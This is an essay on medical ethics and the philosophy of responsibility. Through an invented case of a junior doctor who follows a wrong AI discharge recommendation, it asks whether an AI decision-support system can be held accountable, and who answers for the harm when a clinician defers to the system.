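# Deference to AI Decision Support in Medicine and Who Answers for the Decision

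## What accountability means when software advises a doctor

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation but formally leaves the decision to the clinician. Doctors have always taken advice from sources they could not fully check, such as a textbook, a guideline or a senior colleague on the phone. The software, however, may be more accurate than its user, who often cannot inspect how it works. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about who owes the patient an account of the decision when a clinician follows the software's advice and the patient is harmed as a result, and about whether the system itself could owe one.

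Current AI systems read radiology images, screen for skin cancer and estimate which intensive-care patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026, *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*). *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies and found that most of the research it reviewed concerned diagnosis. Of these studies, 88 dealt with interpreting images and other tests, 26 with treatment decisions, 20 with screening and triage, and 11 with paperwork. A few covered more than one of these areas. The review also found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test it.

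### A case of chest pain

This section uses an invented case throughout. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. She takes his history, examines him, orders blood tests and an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity), and suspects a heart attack. The department's guideline requires her to enter her findings into an AI decision-support system, which her employer has told her is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system rates a heart attack as unlikely and recommends discharge, but she cannot see how it reached that conclusion. Other patients are waiting, and she sends him home. The advice is wrong, and the delay in treatment permanently damages his heart.

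The case above adapts one from *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021). In the original, the system recommends a treatment and gives a 76 percent likelihood of one condition, 13 percent of another and 11 percent for a range of rarer ones. The doctor treats for the likeliest, which fits the symptoms well enough, but the patient turns out to have one of the rare conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous. That doctor has no contrary opinion, whereas the doctor in the version above has to set hers aside to follow the advice.

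The case is an illustration and doesn't show how often such things happen, but the set-up is plausible. In the interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 5 of 11 healthcare professionals and 4 of 20 patients expected that less specialised doctors, such as residents or general practitioners, would partly replace cardiologists by relying on the system.

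### Senses of "responsible"

"Who was responsible for the harm?" has several correct answers because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart listed four of them in 1968 (causal, role, capacity and liability). *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) starts from his list.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. The wrong output, the doctor's decision, the crowded department and the blocked artery all helped cause the damage. A loose electrode could also have helped cause it, so we can call the system a cause without a theory of machine minds. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a post, and people have it before anything goes wrong. The doctor must assess her patient, her consultant must supervise her, the hospital must choose and maintain its equipment, and the manufacturer must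 test what it sells. Hart's capacity-responsibility concerns the abilities, such as understanding and self-control, that a being needs before it makes sense to blame it.

Moral responsibility here mostly means deserving blame or praise. Philosophers usually make it depend on having control over the action and knowing enough about what one was doing. Knowledge is clearly the condition that a doctor advised by software is less likely to meet. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. It can exist without moral fault, as when a hospital has to pay for an employee's negligence even though its managers did everything properly. A careless doctor, meanwhile, may not be liable if the patient happens to come to no harm. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 paper on accountability and safety, distinguishes moral responsibility from liability for this reason.

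Moral responsibility may be more than one thing. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds. An action can be attributable to a person, meaning that it shows what she is like, and she can also be accountable to others for it. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker argued for the three conceptions named in the title and accused his opponents of conflating the first two and neglecting the third. According to a review of his later book *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgement and accountability her regard for others.

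All three apply to the discharge. It is attributable to the doctor if it showed something about her, perhaps timidity in front of anything that looks official. She is answerable for it because somebody can ask why she ranked the system's estimate above her own suspicion. She can reply that her employer had told her the system was more accurate than a cardiologist, and she is answerable whether that reason is good or bad. She is accountable to the patient in Shoemaker's sense if she wanted the cubicle free and didn't take his interests seriously, because he then has grounds to resent her.

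On Shoemaker's theory, a person can be responsible in one of these ways without the others. Angela Smith (2012) disagreed and defended a unified account in reply. If Shoemaker is right, a program that prints reasons beside its output would at most resemble something answerable, and the printed reasons would not show that a patient may properly resent the program.

### The actor and the forum

The senses so far describe the one who acted, but accountability also needs somebody else. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's remark that responsibility has three terms: somebody is responsible, to others, for something. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, built his definition around the "to others" part. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever is entitled to the account.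 The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Suppose the hospital opens an inquiry into the discharge. The doctor writes a statement saying what she did and why. The panel asks whether she had seen the system fail before, whether she thought of calling the consultant, and why she gave her own suspicion so little weight. It then judges whether she acted acceptably, and it can clear her, send her for training or report her to the regulator. This inquiry has every part of Bovens's definition of accountability. He uses "consequences" because "sanctions" would leave out bodies such as ombudsmen, who often get results without being able to punish anyone. But he insists that consequences of some kind must be possible, since without them the doctor would only be supplying information.

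O'Kelly and Dubnick, in *Accountability and its Metaphors*, describe a "relational" way of thinking about accountability, in which one party owes another an account of its conduct and the other may question, judge and sanction it. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which is what people praise when they call a conscientious colleague accountable. *Moral diversity and the challenge of responsibility in AI-CDSS*, a 2026 paper on clinical decision support, uses "relational" more loosely, for any structure that links agents, actions and standards, whether or not one party owes another anything.

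By Bovens's definition, neither transparency nor control alone amounts to accountability, though discussions of medical software easily mistake them for it. A manufacturer that publishes its error rates is being transparent, but no particular forum has questioned it and no consequences need follow. Bovens treats accountability as only one of several forms of control. Others, such as giving orders or setting incentives, direct conduct without requiring anyone to justify it. A hospital that switches the chest-pain system off, or has the manufacturer retrain it, has fully controlled the system but has not yet held it to account, and whether anyone ever could is a separate question.

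In a hospital, the junior doctor faces several forums at once. The patient can ask her for an explanation, complain and sue. Colleagues review the case, and her profession's tribunal can apply its code of conduct to her. Her employer can discipline her through the chain of command. A regulator or inspector can examine the department, and a court can decide what the law requires. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes, since each forum brings its own criteria and a doctor who satisfies her colleagues may still lose in court. The hospital and the manufacturer are also actors with their own forums. Bovens doubts whether clients and citizens always amount to a full forum, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences. A patient who wants more than an explanation usually has to go through one of the other bodies.

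Forums have the reverse difficulty when several people contributed to a decision and an outsider cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member, or each individual in proportion to her contribution. Medical tribunals judge individuals, and try to establish how far one physician met professional standards. That is fairer to her than collective blame, but a tribunal investigating the discharge would learn a good deal about the junior doctor and little about the company that built the software.

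Clinicians seem to expect to answer for decisions they make with AI advice. Most participants in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a UK interview study, thought the clinician should ultimately bear responsibility, though many were unsure how much the developers or the organisation should share. A consultant psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* thought he would probably be liable for following a system's advice because he was the clinician of record, but could not say who would be liable for an error in the advice itself. Interviews like these are evidence of what people believe about responsibility, and those beliefs may be wrong.

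### Blame as a response between people

Bovens describes how an accountability relationship works but says less about what makes somebody a fit party to one. On that question, many philosophers go back to *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture by the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962). Strawson approached blame through the feelings people have towards those they deal with, such as resentment, gratitude, hurt and forgiveness. These "reactive attitudes" respond to the good will, ill will or indifference that somebody's conduct shows. A stranger who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second.

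Strawson contrasted this involved stance with an "objective" one, in which we regard a person as something to manage, treat or train. This contrast separates two kinds of excuse. Some excuses, such as that she did not know or could not help it, deny that the act showed ill will but leave the person's standing as a participant intact. Others suspend the reactive attitudes. Open University teaching material on the lecture divides these into cases where a person was temporarily not fully responsible and cases where she is not fully responsible because of who or how she is, as with a child or an addict.

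The junior doctor would probably offer the first kind of defence, that she did not know the advice was wrong and meant the patient well. If the patient accepts this, his resentment should fade, but he will still have treated her throughout as someone who could have wronged him. His attitude to the software is harder to classify. Most people would agree that anger at a car for breaking down is misplaced. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2022) raises the question of whether this is also true of anger at AI systems that behave more like agents.

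Zimmerman (2016), in *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community*, finds no significant truth in the idea that moral responsibility is essentially interpersonal. He rejects both the view that it consists in answerability and the view that it consists in being open to the reactive attitudes. If he is right, the doctor could be blameworthy even if there were nobody to blame her. His objection does not undermine relational accountability, which concerns who may demand what from whom. A hospital has to settle that whatever blameworthiness turns out to be.

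### Deference and two kinds of authority

Deference means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without settling the question on one's own reasons. If the doctor had looked at the ECG again after reading the output, found that she had misread it, and discharged the patient on that ground, she would have learned from the system without deferring to it. She could then explain her decision to the inquiry by describing what the ECG showed. A doctor who deferred could say only that the system is usually right and that the department required her to use it.

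Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling such a system may feel to a junior doctor much like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. The comparison is useful, partly because of where it fails. The senior colleague has two kinds of authority over her. He has epistemic authority, which means she has good reason to adopt his judgement on a question in place of her own. He also has practical authority, a right to direct what she does, so he can tell her to admit the patient whether or not she agrees. If his advice turns out badly, the inquiry can call him in to explain his reasons.

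The chest-pain system has at most epistemic authority, with no right to command anyone. The pressure to follow its advice comes from the managers who bought it, whoever wrote the guideline, and the colleagues who would want to know why the doctor thought she knew better. In a widely shared view of human control over medical AI, which Pozzi and Santoni de Sio take from earlier work by Braun and colleagues, clinicians themselves decide when to defer and when to act independently. A tired doctor with a queue of patients and an instruction to trust the software may have that freedom only in theory. Holm and colleagues even describe her as "set up" for the error.

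A system can have epistemic authority on a question and still be wrong about a particular patient. Holm and colleagues expect hospitals to introduce these systems when they make fewer errors than clinicians, but they can still make errors. A doctor can therefore defer for good reasons and still do harm, and the bad outcome alone does not show that she was wrong to defer. Deference can be sensible, which distinguishes it from automation bias, psychologists' term for a pattern of error in which people follow wrong automated advice or miss what a system failed to flag.

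### The accountability gap

A standard source for the worry that nobody might be left to answer is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argues that people ordinarily hold the operator responsible for what a machine does as long as it works to specification, because she knows from the manual what to expect and so has control. If the machine departs from its specification, they hold the manufacturer responsible. But when a machine changes its own rules while in use, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that nobody then has enough control to bear the responsibility justly, so society must either give up such machines or live with the gap.

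One of Matthias's examples is a program that learns to identify lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which can cause healthy people serious distress and expense. Matthias sees no way to blame the programmer, who made the safer choice. He also does not think a human expert could check every result, because the program is meant for places that have no expert.

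The example does not carry over unchanged to the emergency department, because a doctor there can overrule the system and in that sense has control. But she has been told, perhaps truly, that the system's judgement is better than hers, so she has little basis for checking it. Much of the rest of the dispute is about whether her presence closes the gap or only hides it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps and one of several causes. In their view, a system need not learn to create a gap. Long chains of contributors and opaque methods can have the same effect, and bureaucracies produced such gaps long before software did. They call the gap Matthias found the culpability gap, where everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap occurs when people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other, and their example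 is a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation of what a public body has done, as might happen if a public hospital sorted emergency patients with a private company's secret method. The active responsibility gap concerns future harm. It occurs when those who design, buy or use a system fail to see their duty to prevent such harm, or lack the means or the will to act on it.

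An accountability gap exists when a patient is owed an account of a harm, but there is no actor from whom any forum could properly demand it. Some harms are plain accidents. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and no one in that case has failed in a way that calls for an answer. In other cases, a responsible party exists, but the inquiry cannot identify it among the many involved. Better records might fix that failure of investigation, but a true gap would remain even after a perfect investigation.

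### Four views of who answers

There are four views on who should answer for the discharge. On the first, the inquiry could examine the AI system, as it might examine a faulty monitor, but could never hold it accountable, because the system is not a rule-subject, meaning a being that a rule binds and that can take the rule as a reason, break it and answer for breaking it. On the second, the system has some place in the accountability relationship, even if a more limited one than a colleague's, and may have standing, the status that entitles a party to make demands or makes it a proper target of them. On the third, the junior doctor remains fully accountable because she made the decision, however good the advice looked. On the fourth, deference leaves a gap in accountability that she cannot fill alone, so others, such as the hospital, the developer or the regulator, have to help fill it.

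These four views can overlap. Somebody who denies that software can be a party to accountability still has to choose between the doctor and a wider group, and a nurse interviewed for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* combined the first view with the third when she said that "the fault is ours" and "We cannot blame AI". *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the wider literature differently, into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them calmly, and those who worry about them, some of whom think the gaps can be filled. That scheme leaves open what kind of thing can be held accountable, which is the question the first two views disagree on.

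The other disagreements are partly about facts. Blaming a doctor for deferring to software looks unfair if she had good reason to defer, so it matters when deference is justified. The view that she stays fully accountable assumes she could have caught the error, and experiments on clinicians who receive wrong advice can test that. The patient's claim depends on whom the law makes liable, and he may need money for his care long before anyone settles the philosophical questions.

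## The view that an AI system cannot be a party to accountability

Suppose the panel investigating the discharge turned from the junior doctor to the chest-pain system. Technicians could pull its logs, rerun the patient's results and show which readings lowered his score. On the first of the four views, the panel would have learned a good deal about the system and would still have received no account from it. The argument runs as follows:

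1. A party is accountable only if somebody entitled to do so can hold it to a rule.
2. Nobody can hold a party to a rule unless that party is a rule-subject.
3. An AI system is not a rule-subject. Its outputs conform to rules or fail to, but the rules do not bind it.
4. So an AI system cannot be accountable for a diagnosis.

The older philosophers behind these premises were not writing about software, and "rule-subject" is shorthand for something they describe in other words. Its definition includes being able to answer for breaking a rule. If this is only a matter of what the term means, premise 2 is true by definition and proves nothing. Premise 2 makes a substantive claim only if the ability to take a rule as a reason is what qualifies somebody to answer for breaking it.

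### Standards and demands

Premise 1 adds a rule to the actor and forum in Bovens's definition. Lechterman (2021) writes in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that most analyses of accountability include such a rule. For example, an employee answers to her employer for her work under her contract, and a noisy neighbour answers to the other residents of the street under local ordinances and ordinary decency.

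Under the premise, a person who holds someone accountable must also be entitled to do so. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, explains why with the example of a man standing on your foot. You could wince, and he might move because he sees that you are in pain and that pain is bad. Anyone else who could move his foot would have the same reason to do so. Or you could demand that he move. If he accepts that demand as valid, he accepts that you have the authority to make it and that you will have grounds for complaint if he doesn't move. Darwall calls the reason your demand gives him "second-personal" because it exists only where one person can address a claim to another.

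Darwall then imagines someone who always avoids stepping on other people's feet and treats the norm against it as supremely important, but denies that anyone may demand this of him and regards himself as accountable to nobody. So a standard can apply to conduct without anyone having a claim to compliance. Darwall's other example is logic, where reason requires us not to contradict ourselves but other people usually have no standing to insist on it.

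A hospital can set a standard for its chest-pain software, such as a maximum rate of missed heart attacks, and test the software's performance against it. If the software fails, the test gives the patient a reason to complain to the hospital, but not, by itself, a claim against the software.

Lechterman reports that Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders hold that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Darwall's account of sanctions counts against this. He argues that a legal sanction is more than a threat, even a justified one, because it gives someone notice of what may legitimately follow if she does not comply. Deleting the chest-pain program might protect the next patient, but it would not give the program notice of anything. Floridi and Sanders can reply that they mean something less demanding by "accountable".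 In that case, part of the disagreement is about what the word means, and premise 1 is about the more demanding relation that the patient presumably wants when he asks for an account.

A doctor also cannot be accountable to the system. A review of Darwall's book *The Second-Person Standpoint* discusses a private whose sergeant has ordered him to do push-ups. If the order is valid and he refuses, he not only makes a mistake but also in some sense wrongs the sergeant. A doctor who overrules the chest-pain system may be making a mistake, and may be defying the managers who told her to use it, but she doesn't wrong the software.

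Darwall makes a related argument against the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*. Raz argued that someone's directives can have authority over you because treating them as authoritative helps you comply better with the reasons you already have. Darwall answers that genuine practical authority makes people accountable for complying with it, and that a record of good advice does not create this accountability. Outperforming the average cardiologist would therefore give the software only epistemic authority over the doctor.

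### Following a rule and fitting one

Premise 2 depends on a distinction between conforming to a rule and being subject to it. Immanuel Kant drew a version of this distinction in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its conception of a law. A dropped stethoscope can only fall as the law of gravity describes. A doctor who repeats a blood test because the protocol calls for it acts on her understanding of the protocol, and she could have skipped the test.

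Kant called the highest form of this capacity autonomy, meaning that a rational agent gives itself the moral law. An article on AIhub argues that people confuse this with the engineering sense of autonomy, and that no current AI system has the Kantian capacity. The warning is fair, since a system can run for hours without supervision and without endorsing any principle. But Kant's contrast does not quite settle where the chest-pain system belongs. Unlike a stethoscope, which cannot depart from the law of gravity, the software can depart from the clinical guideline by recommending discharge for a patient who should stay in hospital under the guideline. The defender of premise 3 therefore has to show that falling short of a rule in this way is different from breaking it.

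In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who learns to add two, writes the series correctly up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. His numbers up to 1000 fit the rule "add two", but they also fit "add two up to 1000 and four after that". So somebody's output can fit a rule without showing that he was following it. For Wittgenstein, following a rule belongs to a shared practice of teaching and correction. He observes that a stranger watching an unfamiliar game could tell mistakes from correct play by how the players behave, just as people's behavior shows when they are correcting a slip of the tongue.

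Trained software can go wrong in the same way as the pupil. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Babushkina imagines a program that distinguishes dogs from wolves with a high reported success rate. All the wolf photographs used to build it had snow in the background, and the program uses the snow to tell the animals apart. Its results fit the rule "label the wolves" until someone shows it a wolf on grass. A chest-pain system could similarly have learned to rely on some feature of how one hospital records its ECGs.

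This shows that good results are poor evidence of rule-following, not that software could never follow a rule. The pupil's difficulty is a human one, and Wittgenstein's answer to it, training and correction within a practice, at least resembles how engineers adjust a model after it gets a labelled example wrong. In *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson apply Wittgenstein to AI and hold that human beings and ordinary computers both satisfy the Extended Church-Turing Thesis, roughly the claim that a standard computer could efficiently simulate whatever they compute. They also illustrate how programmers can encode moral rules. If they are right, the difference between the doctor and the software cannot be that only one of them carries the rule inside it in some form. Premise 3 needs Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely producing the right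 results, but that distinction does not settle whether a given machine follows rules.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H.L.A. Hart distinguished being obliged from having an obligation. A gunman can oblige you to hand over your money, but you have no obligation to give it to him. Hart also described somebody who watches a road junction purely from outside. He notices that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red, and he can predict this very well. The drivers, who have what Hart called the internal point of view, take the red light as a signal that they are to stop and as grounds for criticising anybody who doesn't. A model trained on hospital records is like the observer in one respect, because it can pick up the pattern that doctors usually admit patients with a certain ECG without treating admission as something doctors ought to do.

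Hart, though, thought a rule can bind people who do not accept it. A burglar who has contempt for the law against theft is still subject to it. As Darwall summarises him, a legal system requires at least some people, perhaps only officials, to take the internal point of view. If premise 2 required actual acceptance, no cynic could be held accountable, including a doctor who follows guidelines only to keep her job. Premise 2 can reasonably require only the ability to treat a rule as a reason, whether or not a person uses that ability in a given case.

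Darwall comes closest to stating the premise directly. In an interview with Dall'Agnol (2006), *Morality from the Second-Person Standpoint*, he says that a being needs "second-personal competence" to be responsible to others, meaning the capacity to enter relations of mutual accountability. When we hold somebody responsible, we presuppose that she has this competence. If we learn that she is only acting on a hypnotic suggestion, he says, we cannot intelligibly hold her responsible. Her behaviour might look the same as anyone's, but our demand would not influence whatever controls it.

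Darwall adds that none of this requires him to refute determinism, the doctrine that prior causes fix everything that happens. So the argument should not rest on the claim that machines are caused and people are free. In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) describe a responsible agent as one who can comply with a rule or breach it and whom a rule can motivate. They also accept that factors beyond our control shape everything we do, and point out that threats of punishment would be useless otherwise. If the actions of both robots and people have causes, why is a robot not as blameworthy as a person?

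Verdicchio and Perin answer that an agent needs sentience as well as autonomy. By sentience they mean awareness of one's own capacity to decide, which lets a person regard a deed as her own and take responsibility for it. AI systems lack this, they argue, so blaming one would communicate nothing, and nobody would feel that the responsibility fell on it. People may still suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system. Verdicchio and Perin compare this with the security measures that courts can impose on offenders who are dangerous but, because of severe mental illness, not responsible.

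The comparison with security measures is good, but the case for sentience is weaker. "Sentience" more often means the capacity to feel, and an animal might feel pain without any notion of itself as something that decides. The claim that nobody would feel that responsibility falls on an AI system is also a prediction about people. It could prove false as people get used to software that talks, even if the software becomes no more self-aware. The argument seems to rest mostly on the simpler requirement that the agent can take a rule as a reason.

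### Whether a system can make a mistake

Babushkina's *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis to an AI diagnostic system?* (2022) brings the dispute to medicine. The paper asks whose mistake a wrong diagnosis is, where a mistake means failing to do something that professional competence requires. It concludes that we cannot attribute the mistake to the AI system, whether such systems are tools or something more.

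The tool branch depends on a distinction between errors and mistakes. An error is a gap between the result and the truth, while a mistake connects a failure to somebody's state of mind. For Babushkina, a mistake requires that the agent was aiming at a correct judgement. A man who sincerely believes that an acquaintance stole his wallet, when he left it at home, is mistaken. If he knew where the wallet was, he would be lying, and if he didn't care, he would be bullshitting. The agent must also have been able and at liberty to depart from the procedure that leads to the right answer. The man would have an excuse if a hypnotist had implanted his belief about the wallet.

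Tools meet none of these conditions. They have no beliefs, so they do not aim at truth, and they cannot choose to depart from their function. They do produce errors, as when a blood-pressure monitor with a low battery gives a false reading, or when a model gives bad results because someone applied it to patients unlike those in its data. Babushkina attributes the mistake in the second case to the user. She still distinguishes AI from other instruments because its workings are hard to explain and it can repeat one wrong result on an enormous scale.

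The hypnosis example suggests reading her requirement of liberty as the ability to notice a reason to change course and respond to it, which is again the ability to take something as a reason. This works better than a stricter reading, freedom from prior causes, which may excuse the junior doctor along with the software. It also works better than a looser one that requires only that the output could have varied, since a program that picks its answers partly at random would meet it.

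It is hard even to say that a risk estimate was in error. Suppose the system had put the patient's chance of a heart attack at 2 percent, and 2 in every 100 patients with findings like his are in fact having one. The estimate would be accurate even though he was one of the two. The error would then be in the threshold at which the system recommends discharge, and people chose that threshold.

Babushkina then considers the alternative, assuming for the sake of argument that AI systems are more than tools. She says that anyone who believes this must explain what they are, but she thinks the attribution would fail even if they were persons. To show why, she invents a human diagnostician, Π, who works exactly as an image-reading neural network does. A traveller with fatigue, chest pain and difficulty breathing comes for an examination. Π never meets him. She receives a picture, without knowing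 that it is an X-ray of lungs, and converts it into a map of colour values. She compares the map with patterns that someone else has calculated, under labels that a third person has assigned by criteria she does not know. She reports that the picture is 10 percent similar to the pattern for one condition, 40 percent to another and 50 percent to a third. The traveller turns out to have a different condition.

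Π has not failed to find a similarity, because everything resembles everything else at some level of abstraction. If the match is poor, the fault lies in the patterns or the labels, which she had no part in making. Nor has she failed to work out what is wrong with the traveller, because she never tried to. Babushkina contrasts her with Ω, an ideal clinician, who takes a history, examines the traveller, orders tests and interprets them in light of his complaint. Ω can doubt her first hypothesis and discuss it with colleagues. Diagnosis in this fuller sense follows a profession's recognised rules and norms, and Ω can fail to meet them.

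In the emergency department, the junior doctor did Ω's work and the software did something more like Π's. Babushkina describes the step between them as a slide from "the system indicates X" to "X is most likely" and then to "the patient has X". On this account, the software's score became a diagnosis only when the doctor, who had already taken a history and formed her own suspicion, let it settle the question.

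The second branch is weaker than the first as an argument about AI in general. Babushkina concedes that if Π also built her own comparison patterns, some failures could be hers, unless bad labels or unrepresentative data were to blame. Her example also depends on a system that sees only one picture. Software that asks about symptoms, proposes several explanations and revises them when a test comes back would lack some of Π's limitations, so a defender of premise 3 would need another reason to say that it was not really trying to find out what was wrong. Babushkina offers one in the later paper, where she says that AI does not aim at truth and only fits new information into patterns drawn from old information. This is persuasive for a network that sorts X-rays, but for more flexible systems, including those that developers train on written rules, it comes closer to restating the premise than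 defending it.

Both of her papers connect this to deference. In the first, she worries that clinicians who believe in the algorithm's epistemic authority will be tempted to remove themselves from the decision, even if they know that the system is only there to assist. Blame then moves to something that cannot properly receive it, creating what she calls a blame vacuum. In the second, she argues that whoever relies on an output has an obligation to evaluate it as a reason. Someone who adopts a wolf because a program identified it as a dog has to explain why the output was a good reason to believe that, and cannot account for the adoption by saying that he thought it was a dog.

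The philosopher of technology Wasserziehr shares the worry about misplaced blame, arguing in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more we humanise these systems, the more easily the companies that build them can dodge responsibility. Verdicchio and Perin cite several scholars with similar fears. The worry is a strong reason not to accept "the computer got it wrong" from a hospital's lawyers, but it isn't evidence for premise 3. Darwall argues that we cannot infer who is obliged to whom from what it would be desirable to bring about. If that is right, the effects of calling software accountable, good or bad, don't show whether it is.

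### Trust and care

Trust offers another way to see what the software lacks. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, uses two examples to distinguish trust from reliance. A burglar who has watched a woman leave her house at nine every Monday for a month relies on her to do so again. A man with a painful chronic illness makes an appointment with the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years, confident that she will help. Both men rely on someone, but only the patient trusts the person he relies on. Philosophers explain the difference in several ways. Some say that trust involves believing that the other person has good will, or that she takes our interests to heart because they are ours. Others say that we rely on people when we predict what they will do, and trust them when we judge that they ought to do it.

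The last account matters most here because, under it, trust creates obligations. A clinician who knows that a patient has entrusted something to her is obliged to do it, or at least to genuinely try, and the patient may blame her if she doesn't. Hatherley argues that an AI system cannot bear such an obligation, so a patient can rely on it, as he relies on the sun to rise, but cannot trust it. If a system misdiagnosed a patient who then died, we would hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible.

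Hatherley's argument gives premise 3 less independent support than it seems to. He uses blame to connect trust to obligation, then relies on the observation that blaming an AI system would seem misguided, which would not persuade someone who already doubted it. But he also argues that if AI systems come to outperform clinicians at diagnosis, clinicians will have an epistemic obligation to defer to them. The patient would then still be trusting his doctor, but he would depend on the judgement of a system that had no obligations to him.

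Wagner (2026) argues in *Why care resists coding* that caring for a patient includes responding to his needs as they arise and attending to him as a particular person, and that it requires someone who can be held responsible for how those needs are interpreted and met. In Wagner's example, which could also apply to the man with chest pain, a discharged patient receives automated messages with questions about his symptoms, followed by reassurance, standard advice or a prompt to seek help, depending on his answers. The messages may catch a warning sign, but no professional is there to interpret an ambiguous reply, notice what the patient leaves out or answer for misreading him.

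Wagner also cites an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned patients to scenarios with in-person care, AI-assisted care under a physician's oversight, or AI alone. The AI-only group reported less trust and less satisfaction. This result shows what patients prefer, but they could have the same preference even if software were able to answer for its decisions. Wagner objects to software that stands in for a caregiver. The paper largely sets aside tools that classify images, and it accepts AI that supports a clinician as long as she remains answerable for interpreting its output. The chest-pain system supports clinicians, so Wagner's objection would apply to it only if the hospital began to let it deal with patients directly.

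### "Why did you send me home?"

Suppose the hospital does that, and the patient, now recovering, types this question into a terminal. The doctor sent him home; the system only recommended it. He can ask instead why the system recommended discharge, and an explanation tool might show that his age and a normal first blood test lowered the score.

That would be true and possibly useful, but it is a causal explanation, and Babushkina's later paper sets purely causal explanations aside when the question is moral accountability. We want somebody who is accounting for an action to connect what she believed with what would have justified the action. The doctor can do that, well or badly, by pointing to her employer's assurance about the system, and the patient can reply that she had examined him and the system hadn't.

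The hospital could add a language model to the terminal, so that the answer came in fluent prose with an apology for giving the patient's pain too little weight. The answer would then have the form of an account, but on Darwall's view it would still lack any recognition that the patient was entitled to ask for one. Darwall says that a person whose right has been violated has a special standing to demand compensation, release the other party from paying it, or forgive. The patient can do all of these with the doctor or the hospital. The terminal has no means of compensating him, owes him no debt that he could cancel, and would respond to a message of forgiveness only by generating more text.

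The fluency of the reply matters very little here. The doctor might give a much worse answer, such as that she was tired and can't remember. But he could reject it and press her for a better one, and she would know he had a right to.

A sceptic may object that this assumes what it should prove, since the doctor's words and behaviour are also our only evidence that she recognises his claim. The objection is easy to answer for the original chest-pain system, which takes in findings, returns a score and never receives a demand. It has more force for a language model, which receives demands as text that affects its output. Defenders of premise 3 have done least to establish the part about whether those demands can affect the model as reasons.

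### Infants, hospitals and companies

Premise 2 says that nobody can hold a party to a rule unless it is a rule-subject. A baby who pulls out another patient's drip fits this premise, since she has broken no rule and nobody would call her to account. But people still owe the baby something. In the interview with Dall'Agnol, Darwall allows that we may be responsible to beings who lack second-personal competence, because they might have rights that trustees can claim on their behalf. People can therefore be accountable to a being that cannot itself be held accountable. If the argument works, it shows that an AI system cannot be the one who answers. Whether anybody could owe something to an AI system is a separate question, and Darwall's remark gives no reason to think that rule-following settles it.

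Infants also seem to gradually acquire the ability to take a rule as a reason. Parents tell a toddler off for hitting well before she fully grasps why she shouldn't, and this is partly how she comes to grasp it. Premise 2 therefore treats an ability that comes in degrees as all or nothing.

Organisations are the more serious difficulty. A hospital has no feelings and no awareness of itself as a decider, but patients complain to it, regulators inspect it and courts make it pay. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) collect passages in which legal theorists argue from the accountability of companies to that of robots. Lawrence Solum points out that corporations face criminal liability although they are not human beings. Samir Chopra and Lawrence White suggest that punishing one artificial agent might educate others, if they were intelligent enough, as companies take notice when a court punishes a competitor.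 Bhargava and Velasquez themselves call corporate responsibility a "purported fact", and a defender of the argument against AI accountability could dispute it by saying that holding a hospital accountable is shorthand for holding its staff accountable. That is hard to reconcile with cases in which the hospital owes a patient an explanation and compensation though no member of staff did anything wrong.

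She does better to say that a hospital is a rule-subject. Somebody reads the patient's letter, and a committee can decide that he has a point, rewrite the chest-pain guideline and offer him money. Through these people the hospital can take a rule as a reason. This saves premise 2, but if a hospital qualifies, then a party to accountability need not itself be sentient, and Verdicchio and Perin's requirement is too strict as it stands. They could amend it to require that the organisation include sentient people whose understanding it can draw on.

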